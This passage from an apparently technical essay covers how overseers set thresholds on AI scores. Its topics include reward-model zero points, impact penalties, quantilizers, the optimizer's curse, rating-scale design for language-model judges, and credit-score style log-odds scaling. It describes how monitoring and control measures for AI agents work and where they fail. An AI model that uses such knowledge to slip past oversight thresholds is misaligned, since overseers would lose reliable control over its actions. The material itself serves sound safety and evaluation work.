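Rejection has a score of 0, so the 1 is its term, e⁰. Dividing the probability of choosing an answer by the probability of rejecting them all leaves e^Rᵢ, so Rᵢ is the log-odds of choosing that answer over rejecting everything. Adding a constant to the answers' scores but not to rejection's now changes how often the model predicts a rejection. Suppose that, on the scale in the table, rejection is worth 4.0 for the first prompt and −2.0 for the second. Subtracting these values gives scores of 1.1 and −1.0 for the first pair of answers, and 1.0 and −1.1 for the second. A threshold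 of 0 now passes only the better answer to each prompt.

This zero means "acceptable for this prompt". Rho and Lee assume that raters tolerate more in creative writing than in a factual answer, so two answers at 0 may differ greatly in quality. An overseer can still use the score to block unacceptable answers, but not to compare the worth of answers across prompts.

The zero also moves if a developer rebalances the training data, a common step when one outcome is rare. Suppose raters reject both answers 10% of the time and choose each answer 45% of the time, and the developer resamples the data until each outcome makes up a third of it. Every reward then falls by about 1.5, according to Rho and Lee's formula for the bias. An answer that should score 1.0 instead scores −0.5, so a threshold of 0 blocks it.

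In *ZeroPoint*, Marín (2026) assigns a value of zero to "no option fits" in a small model that chooses from a list, such as a list of queues for a support ticket. Each option gets a positive score, and the model chooses the highest-scoring one only if its score exceeds about 1.17, whatever the list. The scale has a zero but no unit, because a developer could double all the scores and the setting that converts them to probabilities without changing any decision. The threshold would then be about 2.34.

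Marín's experiments suggest that the fixed zero matters less than the training examples. He trained several output layers on the same underlying network. The layer with the fixed zero made 69.7% of decisions correctly, and one with an ordinary "none of these" category made 69.6% correctly. A layer trained only on lists containing a right answer, which abstained when its confidence was low, made 61.3% correctly. Being able to detect when nothing fits also didn't make the model good at choosing the right option. In a comparison with other systems, it put the right option first in 43.8% of the cases that had one, compared with 58.4% for a much larger model. When Marín removed the correct queue from a ticket's list, the model chose a wrong one with at least 90% confidence in 18.7% of cases.

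#### A standard answer as the reference

Another possible zero point is the reward of the answer that an ordinary model would have given. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated twelve reference answers to each prompt and subtracted their average reward from the reward of each candidate. This can't change the order of candidates within a prompt, but it made selection across prompts worse for all six reward models, lowering the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Subtraction replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers, and the replacements had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for the answers they replaced.

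The reason is that the standard answer is better on some prompts than on others. It may deserve a 4 on an easy prompt, so that an excellent candidate scores about zero, and a 1 on a hard prompt, so that a mediocre candidate scores well above zero. Scoring against the standard answer is right if the user will get that answer instead, because the score then measures what the candidate adds. But the task in this experiment was to collect the best answers overall, and this method is wrong for that. In general, the reference should be whatever will happen if the option fails the threshold.

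### Learning the zero from ratings

A developer can collect ratings of single answers instead of adding a reference option, and train the reward model to match those ratings. The ratings determine the correct offset for each prompt, because adding 2 to rewards that otherwise match the ratings would make every one of them wrong by 2.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski isolated the effect by training the same model in three ways. All three versions learned the differences between answers to the same prompt. One also learned each prompt's average rating, another learned averages shuffled among prompts, and the third learned no averages. On 1,123 new prompts, the larger of two model sizes selected answers rated 0.118 points higher with the correct averages than with none, and 0.111 points higher than with the shuffled ones. These gains are small on a scale of 0 to 4, but they appeared in every repetition.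 The version without averages ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%), so a developer who looked only at that figure would have picked the worse model for a threshold.

Coarse labels can also partly fix what a score means. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a language model rates an answer from 1 to 9, and the score is the average of the nine digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Part of the training data is labelled "bad" (1–3), "normal" (4–6) or "good" (7–9). The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 26.7% before this training, 10.6% after training on preferences alone, and 5.2% after training with the labels as well. When the researchers scored 100 answers that experts had picked as good and 100 picked as bad, training with the labels pushed the two groups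 towards opposite ends of the scale. A threshold of 7 on such a score therefore has a rough meaning, but that meaning depends on the quality of the labels. For general-purpose data, an AI system wrote the labels and people made simple corrections. The researchers suspect that the resulting errors explain why the model's rankings improved on some benchmarks and not on others.

*WildReward* (2026) sorts users' reactions in real conversations into four ordered levels, with "positive engagement" above correcting an error. It trains the reward model to predict the level without assuming that the levels are evenly spaced. This yields many labels with little effort, but user satisfaction isn't quite the same as helpfulness. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski included this model in their HelpSteer test, the answers it selected had an average rating of 3.24, no better than those selected by the other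 reward models.

### Two endpoints, or a unit that people already know

A reference option supplies only the zero. To get a unit as well, a designer can fix the values of two outcomes. Health economists do this by giving death a value of 0 and full health a value of 1. In the standard gamble, a patient imagines choosing between living with a condition for certain and taking a treatment that brings full health with probability p and immediate death otherwise. The researcher varies p until the patient has no preference between the two. If that happens at 85%, the condition has a value of 0.85, because a gamble with an 85% chance of 1 and a 15% chance of 0 averages 0.85.

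A year in that condition then counts as 0.85 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and a treatment that adds four such years is worth 3.4. Health services can set a threshold on the price of a QALY and apply it to very different treatments. The weakness is that the values depend on how people are questioned. Many people dislike any gamble with death and demand a very high p, so the standard gamble tends to give higher values than methods that ask people to trade years of life or mark a point on a line. Conditions that patients consider worse than death need a different question and get negative values. The method also treats the distance from death to full health as equal for everyone, which is a moral convention rather than a measurement.

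For an AI agent, the endpoints might be "the company loses its customer database" at 0 and "the agent completes the task perfectly" at 1. If an overseer would accept at most a 0.1% chance of losing the database to turn a mediocre result into a perfect one, the mediocre result scores 0.999. With an endpoint this bad, nearly all of the agent's everyday work scores between 0.99 and 1. A milder low endpoint would spread those scores out, but a real disaster would then score far below zero.

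Money and time have units that people already use. Suppose a scorer estimates how many minutes of work each of an agent's optional tasks would save, and a reviewer needs five minutes to check each one. The natural threshold is five minutes, because running a task that saves less would lose time overall. The overseer can test the estimates against timed work, which is impossible for a unitless reward of 3.2.

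But a minute of a reviewer's time is worth more when the queue is long, and a dollar is worth more to a small firm than to a large one. Harm may also grow faster than the amount lost. A firm that easily absorbs a $1,000 loss may go bankrupt after losing $1 million, which makes the second loss more than a thousand times as bad. For harms such as a breach of privacy, someone has to invent the price, so a precise unit can hide a very rough guess.

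### Counting side effects in small actions

Side effects have neither a market price nor an obvious endpoint. A 2018 proposal called attainable utility preservation takes its unit from a trivial action. It defines an action's impact as how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals, in either direction, compared with doing nothing. The agent also estimates the impact of a small reference action, such as switching on a machine that makes one paperclip, and expresses every other impact as a multiple of that. The designer sets an allowance of N units, and the agent ranks its plans by:

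value for the task − (impact in reference units) / N

The task's value lies between 0 and 1, so a plan with an impact of more than N units scores below zero, and the agent would do better to do nothing. With an allowance of N = 10, a plan with a value of 0.9 and an impact of 4 units scores 0.5, while one with a value of 1.0 and an impact of 12 units scores −0.2.

The designer doesn't need to know the right allowance in advance. They can start with a very small N, at which the agent does almost nothing, and raise it a little at a time until the agent does useful work. Later theoretical work on the same idea showed when this is safe. If every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable one, and the reasonable plans differ in value by at least 0.3, then the agent can come to prefer a catastrophic plan only at an allowance at least three times the one at which it first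 prefers a reasonable plan. An agent that starts to be useful by an allowance of 5 would choose no catastrophic plan below 15, so a designer raising the allowance one unit at a time would have plenty of room to stop.

The tenfold gap is an assumption about the impact measure, and a designer can't confirm it by watching the agent behave well at low allowances. A designer who starts at 50 may already be past the safe range. According to the proposal itself, nobody knows which plans one more unit will permit until they try it, and people who want more from the agent will be tempted to keep raising N. The unit can also fail, because if the agent estimates the impact of the reference action as nearly zero, even harmless plans appear to have an enormous impact. The design errs towards caution here and forbids all action if the estimate is exactly zero. The measure counts change rather than harm,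 so repairing a broken service can use up as much of the allowance as breaking it. The proposal's experiments used tiny grid worlds, where listing every goal is easy.

### Ranks instead of values

A designer who can't find a credible zero or unit can use only the order of the scores. Meta's percentile threshold for code changes does this for risk. For value, the best-known version is the quantilizer, an agent that starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as those a careful employee might take. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top share q, rather than always picking the highest-scoring action. Doubling all the scores or adding 15 to them doesn't change the ranking, so the same actions stay in the top share.

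The random choice also limits the damage from errors in the score. With q at 10%, the quantilizer is at most ten times as likely to take any given action as someone who picks from the whole collection at random. So if ordinary actions cause $2 of hidden damage on average, the quantilizer's actions will cause at most $20 on average, even if some of their scores are badly wrong. With q at 1%, the limit is $200. The overseer has a threshold with a known limit on average damage, provided that the collection consists of ordinary actions.

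A rank can't show whether an action is good enough. If all the available actions are bad, so are the top 10%, and if the collection improves, a top-10% cutoff starts to exclude actions that used to pass. Ranks also don't correct the offsets of a Bradley–Terry model. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the order, but adding 6.1 only to the scores of one prompt's answers moves them above the answers to all the other prompts.

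*UtilityBench* combines ranks with a reference option. It ranks a model's answers by the model's own scores, keeps a top share of them and treats the rest as refusals, then averages the utility over all shares from 0% to 100%. A serious mistake near the top of the ranking lowers the result more than one near the bottom. This is a fair way to compare models, but an overseer who plans to keep 20% of answers needs to know the utility at 20%, which the average doesn't show.

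### Why the highest scores are too high

Even with a sound zero and unit, options above a high threshold are worth less on average than their scores suggest, because the threshold selects for positive errors as well as high true values. Suppose each score is the option's true value plus an independent error, and that true values and errors have the same distribution, centered on zero. Options that score 2 then have an average true value of 1, so an overseer who expects them to deliver 2 will get half of that on average. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, occurs even if the scorer is unbiased and nobody tries to inflate the scores.

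If values and errors follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected true value is:

score × (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If the errors are half as widely spread as the true values, a score of 2 implies an expected value of 1.6, and if they are twice as widely spread, it implies 0.4. If both have a standard deviation of 1, only about 8% of the options that score exactly 2 are worth 2 or more, and another 8% are worth less than 0. To let through only options with an expected value of at least 2, the overseer would have to raise the threshold from 2 to 4, which would cut the share of options that pass from about 8% to about 0.2%.

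Moving the threshold is enough only if the scorer is equally reliable on every kind of case. Suppose its errors are half as spread out as the true values for routine tasks, and twice as spread out for unusual ones. A routine task that scores 1.5 then has an expected value of 1.2, while an unusual one that scores 3 has an expected value of 0.6. A threshold of 2 on the raw score admits the unusual task and rejects the better one. The designer can avoid this by shrinking each score according to the reliability of its own group before anyone sets a threshold. To do that, the designer has to estimate the errors. Scoring the same case several times reveals the random errors but not a mistake that the scorer makes every time, so the designer also needs some cases whose value people have judged independently.

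The problem grows with the number of options. Rho and Lee had a small language model write candidate continuations of film reviews, kept the one with the highest reward, and counted how often the chosen continuation scored above zero but was unacceptable. This happened 104 times with one candidate per prompt and 210 times with 32. The average quality of the chosen continuations rose over the same range, so someone who watched only the average would have missed the extra failures.

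Their correction raises the threshold with the number of candidates. On a hard prompt, 90% of single answers might correctly score below zero. The chance that all 32 candidates do so is 0.9³², or about 3%, so at least one will almost certainly pass a threshold of zero. For all 32 to fall below the threshold 90% of the time, only about 0.3% of single answers can exceed it. In the experiment, this meant a threshold of 0.26 for 4 candidates and 0.75 for 32. Using the higher thresholds and stopping the search at the first success cut false acceptances from 210 to 63, but it also cut the share of acceptable answers that the system accepted from 95.4% to 65.7%. The experiment used a sentiment classifier with added random noise in place of human raters, so the errors were likely more regular than those of real people.

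## Choosing the range, spacing and number of steps

Even when a score has a zero and a unit, the designer has to choose how many values the scorer can give and how far apart they are. These choices limit the thresholds an overseer can set. Suppose reviewers can check 300 of an agent's 10,000 daily actions, and a scorer rates each action's risk as a whole number from 1 to 5. If 150 actions get a 5 and 900 get a 4, the overseer can send reviewers 150 actions by setting the threshold at 5 or 1,050 by setting it at 4, but no threshold will send them 300.

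A coarse scale also hides real differences. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) gives the example of two proof steps that deserve scores of 3.6 and 4.4. On a whole-number scale, both get a 4.

More steps help with both problems, up to a point. Rounding to steps of width w adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29w. If a scorer's answers about the same case already vary with a standard deviation of 5 points on a 0–100 scale, steps of 1 point leave the total error at about 5.0, steps of 5 points raise it only to 5.2, and steps of 20 points raise it to 7.6. Very fine steps add almost no information about a case, but they still let an overseer adjust the number of flags.

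Fine scales also have drawbacks. Readers may think that an action with a score of 72 is riskier than one with 71, when the scorer could easily have ranked them the other way round on another day. There is also less evidence about each score. If 100 harmful actions a day are spread evenly over 101 possible scores, each score gets about one, compared with 20 on a five-step scale. And nobody can write a distinct description for each of 101 scores.

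The spacing of the steps matters as much as their number. On a scale of whole percentages, risks of 0.4% and 0.001% both round to 0, although the first is 400 times the second. Linear spacing is fine for minutes or dollars, and for probabilities if the plausible thresholds lie between 10% and 90%. If the thresholds lie near 1% or 0.1%, logarithmic spacing works better, because each step then multiplies the risk by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount.

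Dai and Wang (2026) note in *Beyond 0–100* that, according to research on questionnaires, five to seven categories work best for human raters. With fewer, people can't express distinctions they notice, and with many more, rating takes too much effort and tires them. But Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, cite work in which people who rated computer-written text agreed with each other more on fine scales than on coarse ones. Language models don't get tired, but long scales cause a different problem for them.

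### Clustering on round numbers

Dai and Wang asked six language models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them rate their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers, and its three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of the total. GPT-5.2 gave a rating of 95 in 42.1% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68.4%.

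The researchers then changed the length of the scale. Their main measure, metacognitive efficiency, is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how well it does the task. At a value of 1, the confidence captures all the available information, and at 0 it captures none.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
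| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

All six models, and a seventh added as a check, did best on 0–20 and worst on 0–5. The 0–20 scale beat 0–100 by a modest but consistent margin. Part of the pattern may come from the measure, which counts an answer as confident if its score is above 90% or 95% of the range. On a scale of 0–5 or 0–10, only the top score counts, so an answer given high but not full confidence is excluded. The result is therefore strongest as evidence about thresholds near the top of the scale.

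An unusual range may not stop models from favouring multiples of five. On Dai and Wang's 0–73 scale, these still made up 71% to 83% of the answers. On a 3–38 scale, one model gave answers well outside the range in 21% of cases. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 didn't help either, because the models' answers stayed near 100 and GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69. Dai and Wang suspect that the models favour numbers that are common in their training text. In the two model families whose internal probabilities they could inspect, multiples of five accounted for 92% to 94% of the probability on the 0–100 scale and 67% to 70% on the 0–20 scale.

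#### What a cluster does to a threshold

Suppose an overseer accepts GPT-5.2's answers when their stated confidence is at or above a cut-off, and sends the rest to a person. Of every 1,000 answers, 421 have a stated confidence of exactly 95. Raising the cut-off from 94 to 96 would send all 421 to the person, along with any answers at 94, so a two-point change would reclassify at least 42% of all answers. GPT-5.2 was right in 85% of the answers with a stated confidence of 95, so about 358 of the 421 would be correct and 63 wrong.

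No threshold can split the 421 items, because they share the same score, so an overseer with time for 200 more reviews has to choose between reviewing none of them and all of them. Elsewhere on the scale, moving the threshold a long way between two commonly used scores may change almost nothing, which could lead the overseer to think that the threshold hardly matters.

Software flaws tied at a CVSS score of 9.8 pose the same difficulty, and the remedies are similar. The overseer can review a random 200 of the 421, which should catch about 30 of the 63 wrong answers, or use a second score to decide which to review first. Before offering a threshold, the designer should count how many cases receive each score, because the scorer may use far fewer steps than the instructions list.

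### Which scale agrees best with people

Li and colleagues compared the scores that models and people give to texts. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six collections covering topics such as toxic language, moral choices and the quality of summaries. The researchers used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical scores, to measure agreement between the average human score and the average model score. Unlike a rank correlation, it falls if one side always scores a point higher than the other, so it is a suitable measure when people will apply a threshold to the score itself.

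Agreement between people and models was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The average gap between their scores was 11.1%, 11.5% and 12.2% of the range, respectively. The ranking of the three scales varied by task, with 0–10 best for open-ended answers to users' questions and 0–100 best for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

The weak result for 0–10 may have more to do with the people than with the models. The models agreed with each other slightly more on 0–10 than on the other scales, while the people agreed with each other slightly less. The six men's agreement with the models fell from 0.839 on 0–5 to 0.751 on 0–10, while the six women's fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. With so few raters, a couple of people using the 0–10 scale unusually could account for much of the difference.

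There is stronger evidence that scores don't carry over from one scale to another. When researchers had the same model rate the same items on all three scales and converted the scores to a common range, agreement averaged about 0.95 for toxic language but only 0.74 for open-ended answers. An overseer who has used a threshold of 3 out of 5 therefore can't assume that 60 out of 100 will select the same cases.

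In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), people rated about 500 sentences for toxicity and about 500 for sentiment (how positive or negative they were), always from 1 to 7. Ten models then rated the same sentences in 120 combinations for each task, using three levels of detail in the instructions and four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 with two decimals, and 0 to 100. The researchers converted every score to the 1–7 range and compared it with the average human rating.

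| Scale given to the model | Average size of bias | Average error per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.09 | 0.43 |

Bias here is a consistent tendency to score too high or too low. The two fine scales together had a bias of 0.08 points and an error of 0.44, compared with 0.15 and 0.55 for the two coarse ones. Some of the reduction in error comes from less rounding. The average of ten or fifteen people's scores is often a number like 4.4, and a model that has to answer in whole numbers will miss such averages by about a quarter of a point even if its judgement is perfect.

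The models overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average on the −3 to 3 scale, even though it has the same seven steps as 1 to 7. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the cause is that zero suggests "neutral". This is plausible, because a harmless sentence should get −3, and a score of 0 is equivalent to 4 out of 7. If the models made that mistake with one sentence in ten, the average would rise by 0.3. They overrated toxicity less when the instructions explained the scores in detail. For sentiment, where the middle of the scale really is neutral, −3 to 3 produced no more bias than 1 to 7.

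Changing only the scale shifted one model's toxicity bias by 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the range, in the most extreme case. After such a shift, a threshold of 5 would catch sentences that used to score just above 4. The average shift was much smaller, at 0.19 points for toxicity and 0.06 for sentiment. Excluding the −3 to 3 scale, the largest shift for toxicity was 0.29 points.

#### Why the recommendations differ

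The three studies favour 0–20, 0–5 and the finest scales available, but they asked different questions.

| | Dai and Wang | Li and colleagues | Vaugrante and Hagendorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model scored | Its confidence in its own answer | Texts of six kinds | Toxicity and sentiment of sentences |
| What changed | Number of whole-number steps | Range, with fractions allowed | Range, steps and position of zero |
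| Standard of comparison | Whether the answer was right | People using the same scale | People using 1 to 7 |
| Best scale | 0–20 | 0–5 | 0–1 and 0–100 |

Li and colleagues allowed fractions, so a rater on their 0–5 scale could answer 3.7. Their result is about the range of numbers and doesn't support a scale with only six steps. The result also includes changes in how people score, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff excluded by design. Dai and Wang didn't use human ratings, and a scale could easily be good at separating right answers from wrong ones but still give numbers that people wouldn't choose.

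None of the three is a general rule, and other evidence suggests that there isn't one. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tested five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of a model and a set of texts, and each range was the best in at least one combination. They also chose the range and the method of reading the score on one part of the data and tested that choice on another. This gave an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.187, compared with 0.149 for always using 1–5 and 0.181 for always using 1–10. A trial on local data was therefore worthwhile compared with always using 1–5, but made little difference compared with always using 1–10.

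For a stated confidence, a 0–20 scale is a sensible starting point because it did better than 0–100 for every model tested. For ratings of text, the evidence favours allowing fractions or fine steps, and not putting zero in the middle of the scale when the quality has no negative side. The designer should settle the scale before anyone sets a threshold, since changing it later means setting the threshold again.

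### Finer scores from the same model

A designer doesn't have to use the number that a model writes. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they calculate a probability for every possible next token before one is chosen. If the answer is a rating r from 1 to 5, the designer can read the probabilities of the five digits and average them:

score = sum of r × P(r)

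If a model assigns probabilities of 30% to 3, 60% to 4 and 10% to 5, the score is their probability-weighted average, 3.8. With 60% on 4 and 40% on 5, the score is 4.4. The model would most likely write 4 in both cases. The reward model trained on "bad", "normal" and "good" labels computes its scores this way from nine digits.

The method works best when the digits have nearly all the probability. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) found that, in ratings of summaries, the five digits together always had at least 99.97% of it. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that the written verdict reduces this number to one bit, which creates many ties and loses most of the ranking information.

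Liu and colleagues found that averaged scores usually matched people's rankings of texts better than written scores did. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combined averaging with a longer scale and counted how often a model's scores for two answers conflicted with its choice when it compared them directly. With Llama-3.1-70B, conflicts fell from 23.3% of pairs to 14.9%. Some of this drop is automatic, because equal scores count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, and averaged scores are rarely equal.

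A better ranking doesn't guarantee a usable scale here either. The formula printed in *TrustJudge* converts the probabilities with an exponential function before averaging them. Taken literally, it would put every score on a 1-to-100 scale between about 49.7 and 51.3. These scores might still rank answers well, but none would reach a threshold of 80.

#### When token probabilities mislead

Scores with several digits can ruin the method without any visible error. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a 0–100 score for whether a text is coherent. The scoring model wrote each digit as a separate token, so a program that read only the first token would have taken 85 for 8. Every text would then have fallen below the minimum score and been rejected. The researchers caught this in a test beforehand and used written scores instead, although this brought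 back the round numbers. Another solution is a scale on which every score is a single token, such as 1 to 9.

Averaging over token probabilities also depends on how many of them a service reveals. *Auditing the Judge* mentions a commercial service that reveals only the 20 most probable tokens, which is enough for nine digits but not for a scale with 101 values. And if a model reasons at length before answering, it may put almost all the probability on one token. The guard model whose scores were 99.8% zeros and ones would gain very little from averaging.

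Very different sets of probabilities can also have the same average. A model that is certain of a 3 and a model that gives 1 and 5 equal probability both produce an average of 3.0. This may not matter for a value score, but for a risk score the second case could be much more worrying. The overseer can instead set a threshold on the combined probability of the top ratings, which is 0% in the first case and 50% in the second. This probability describes which ratings the model is likely to write, so the overseer still needs to check it against how often harm follows.

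#### Averaging several runs

Where token probabilities aren't available, the designer can ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and average the answers. Five runs on a 0–10 scale give 51 possible averages instead of 11 scores, but require five times as many model calls. The individual answers also still cluster on round numbers. With the randomness setting at 1, 88% of GPT-5.2's answers on the 0–100 scale were still multiples of five.

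Using different models helps more, because they don't all make the same mistakes. Even so, they share many of them. If each of m scorers has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)

Liu and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.78 among six small models. If the models' errors are that correlated, averaging all six cuts the standard deviation of the error by only about 10%, and averaging an unlimited number of similar models would cut it by only 12%. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a larger benefit, with 35% to 37% less bias in averages over three different models than in single models. These results are compatible because one model's tendency to score high can cancel another's tendency to score low, while all of them still misjudge the same difficult sentences. For an overseer, averaging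 makes the number of flags more predictable but does less to ensure that the right cases are flagged.

### Points that double the odds

Lenders have long used a scale with logarithmic spacing. A credit score is built from the odds of repayment, which are the number of borrowers who repay for each one who defaults. At odds of 30:1, one borrower in 31 defaults, or 3.2%. The score is:

points = offset + factor × ln(odds)

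The designer fixes the two constants with two decisions. One is the score that a chosen level of odds should have, for example 600 points at 30:1. The other is how many points it takes to double the odds, for example 20. Doubling the odds always adds ln 2, or 0.693, to their logarithm, so:

factor = 20 / ln 2 = 28.85

offset = 600 − 28.85 × ln 30 = 501.9

The offset is the score of a borrower who is as likely to default as to repay. Every other score follows:

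| Points | Odds of repayment | Share who default | Defaults per 1,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 15:1 | 6.3% | 63 |
| 600 | 30:1 | 3.2% | 32 |
| 620 | 60:1 | 1.6% | 16 |
| 640 | 120:1 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 660 | 240:1 | 0.4% | 4 |
| 700 | 960:1 | 0.1% | 1 |

The conversion is meant to make scores easier to read, according to *scale double*, a documentation page for credit-scoring software. The conversion doesn't improve the predictions.

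Converting odds to points requires a good estimate of the odds. In *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores*, Sinay, Jiang and Jennings (2025) started with a model that gave each loan a number between 0 and 1. They divided about 20,000 loans into 20 groups by that number, counted the good and bad loans in each, and fitted a curve from the model's number to the logarithm of the odds. They then converted the odds to points, aiming for odds of 4.7:1 at 650 points that double every 30 points.

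When the curve was a straight line, loans scoring around 650 had actual odds of 6.6:1, so a lender who expected 17.5% of them to go bad would have seen 13%. With a more flexible curve, the odds were 4.3:1. The flexible curve also spread the loans over 347 whole-number scores instead of 227, which gives a lender more places to put a threshold. Both curves put the loans in the same order, except that the flexible one leaves fewer ties after rounding.

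#### Why this suits rare harms

When an event is rare, doubling the odds against it almost exactly halves its probability. If every 20 points on a credit score doubles the odds against default, an overseer who raises the threshold from 600 to 620 knows that the riskiest borrowers who still qualify are half as likely to default as before. Raising it from 680 to 700 has the same effect. A scale of whole percentages would not show the difference between the risks at 680 and 700, because both round to 0%.

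The same construction works for an agent's risk score. Suppose a designer assigns 0 points to a 0.1% chance of harm and adds 10 points for each doubling of the odds. A 1% chance then scores 33, a 10% chance scores 68 and an even chance scores 100. Risks below 10% take up about two thirds of this scale, but only a tenth of a percentage scale. If only 1% of actions are harmful, most of the thresholds an overseer would consider are below 10%.

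Evidence also combines more simply on such a scale. If a fact is three times as common among borrowers who repay as among those who default, and is independent of the other evidence, it triples the odds of repayment. On the scale with 600 points at 30:1, that adds 32 points whatever the borrower's previous score.

Spreading out small risks doesn't make them easier to measure. A group of 1,000 loans at 700 points should contain about one default, and finding none or three would be very weak evidence about whether the score is right. The conversion also can't separate cases to which the scorer gave the same score.

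#### What lay readers miss

On the scale in the table, a borrower with 640 points is eight times as likely to default as one with 700, but the gap may seem small because three-digit scores look like exam marks. A change of 20 points means that the odds have doubled or halved, but it can look like noise. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, reports that about 25% of its scores change by more than 20 points in three months.

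As with any log-odds scale, the same step in points changes the number of defaults by different amounts depending on the starting score. Going from 600 to 620 points means 16 fewer defaults per 1,000 loans, but going from 640 to 660 means only 4 fewer.

Readers may also mistake the risk at the threshold for the average risk of everyone who passes. If the minimum score is 640, 0.8% is the default rate of borrowers who only just qualify. Borrowers with higher scores default less often, so the average rate for everyone who qualifies is below 0.8%.

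Finally, people can interpret a score only if they know the odds it stands for. A score of 620 means a default rate of 1.6% in the table, but 1% with the preset values in *scale double*, which put 600 points at 50:1. In FICO's own illustration, the odds at 620 are 3:1, so a quarter of borrowers fail to repay as agreed. On the scale used by Sinay and colleagues, the figure is about 30%. These scales also differ in what counts as a bad loan.

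The change in odds per point can also vary between groups scored on the same scale. When FICO applied its formula to people whose credit files had no activity in the past six months, it found that the odds rose less steeply with the score than for other borrowers. The same 20 points therefore represented a smaller difference in risk for them, which a lender could not have known from the score alone.

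## Anchoring points on the scale

A lender can look up the odds behind a credit score of 620. When a scorer rates the harm an agent's command could do from 1 to 5, there are no odds to look up, so the designer has to explain what a 4 is. An anchor is anything that fixes the meaning of a point on the scale, as a reference option does for the zero of a value score. For the agent in the running example, a 4 could have any of these anchors:

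| Anchor | What a score of 4 means |
|---|---|
| An example | As bad as deleting a week of orders that staff can restore from a backup |
| A word | "High risk" |
| An action | A person must approve the command before it runs |
| A comparison group | Riskier than 60% of last month's commands, but not in the top 20% |

A threshold of 4 means something different in each row. With the example, the overseer decides how much damage is too much. With the comparison group, they decide what share of commands reviewers will see, which is about two fifths if this month resembles the last. With the action, they have nothing to decide, because the designer has already chosen when a person steps in. With the word, nearly everything is left open because, as *Rating Scales and Shared Meaning* points out, people can only read a label through their own understanding of it.

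The digits next to a label affect how people read it. In *Rating scales numeric values may change the meaning of scale labels* (1991), people rated their success in life from "not at all" to "extremely" successful. When the scale was numbered 0 to 10, 34% chose a number from 0 to 5. When it was numbered −5 to 5, 13% chose a number from −5 to 0, probably because a negative number suggests failure and not just a lack of success. Labels can also be harsher than their designers realise. *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters* found this for the usual labels in job appraisals, which push ratings towards the top of the scale.

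### Scales built from examples

In 1963, Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall published the standard method for anchoring a scale with examples, which they developed for head nurses who had to rate other nurses. The result is now called a behaviourally anchored rating scale. People who know the job name the qualities that matter and write examples of good and bad behaviour for each. A second group gets the examples in mixed order and assigns each one to a quality. The designer drops any example that the group doesn't assign to the quality it was written for. Smith and Kendall called this step retranslation, because it resembles checking a translation by having someone else translate it back. Judges then rate how good or bad the behaviour in each remaining example is. The designer keeps the examples the judges agree on and places each on the scale at its average rating.

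Suppose five reviewers rate two of the agent's past commands from 1 to 5. The first gets 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3, and the second gets 1, 5, 2, 5 and 3. Both average 3.2, but only the first can serve as an anchor, because the reviewers agreed on it. For the second, some reviewers may have considered the lost data and others whether the agent had permission, which would mean the scale mixes two qualities.

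The method takes a lot of work. *The Development of Performance Evaluation Scales for First-Level Army Civilian Supervisors* (Sadacca, Kralj and colleagues, 1994) describes seven four-hour workshops in which 93 supervisors wrote 841 examples. Three psychologists sorted the examples into categories, revising the categories after each batch, and other groups of supervisors did the retranslation. The project produced 13 scales.

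Researchers disagree about whether the effort pays off. In a hospital trial, *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* (1974), pairs of supervisors agreed slightly more, and felt slightly more confident, with Smith and Kendall's scale than with a simpler numerical one. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991) cites several reviews which concluded that the format makes very little difference as long as the qualities and anchors are clearly defined. But it also notes that some of the comparisons were flawed because their designers had used the full procedure to choose the qualities for both scales, so the simpler scale already had most of the benefit.

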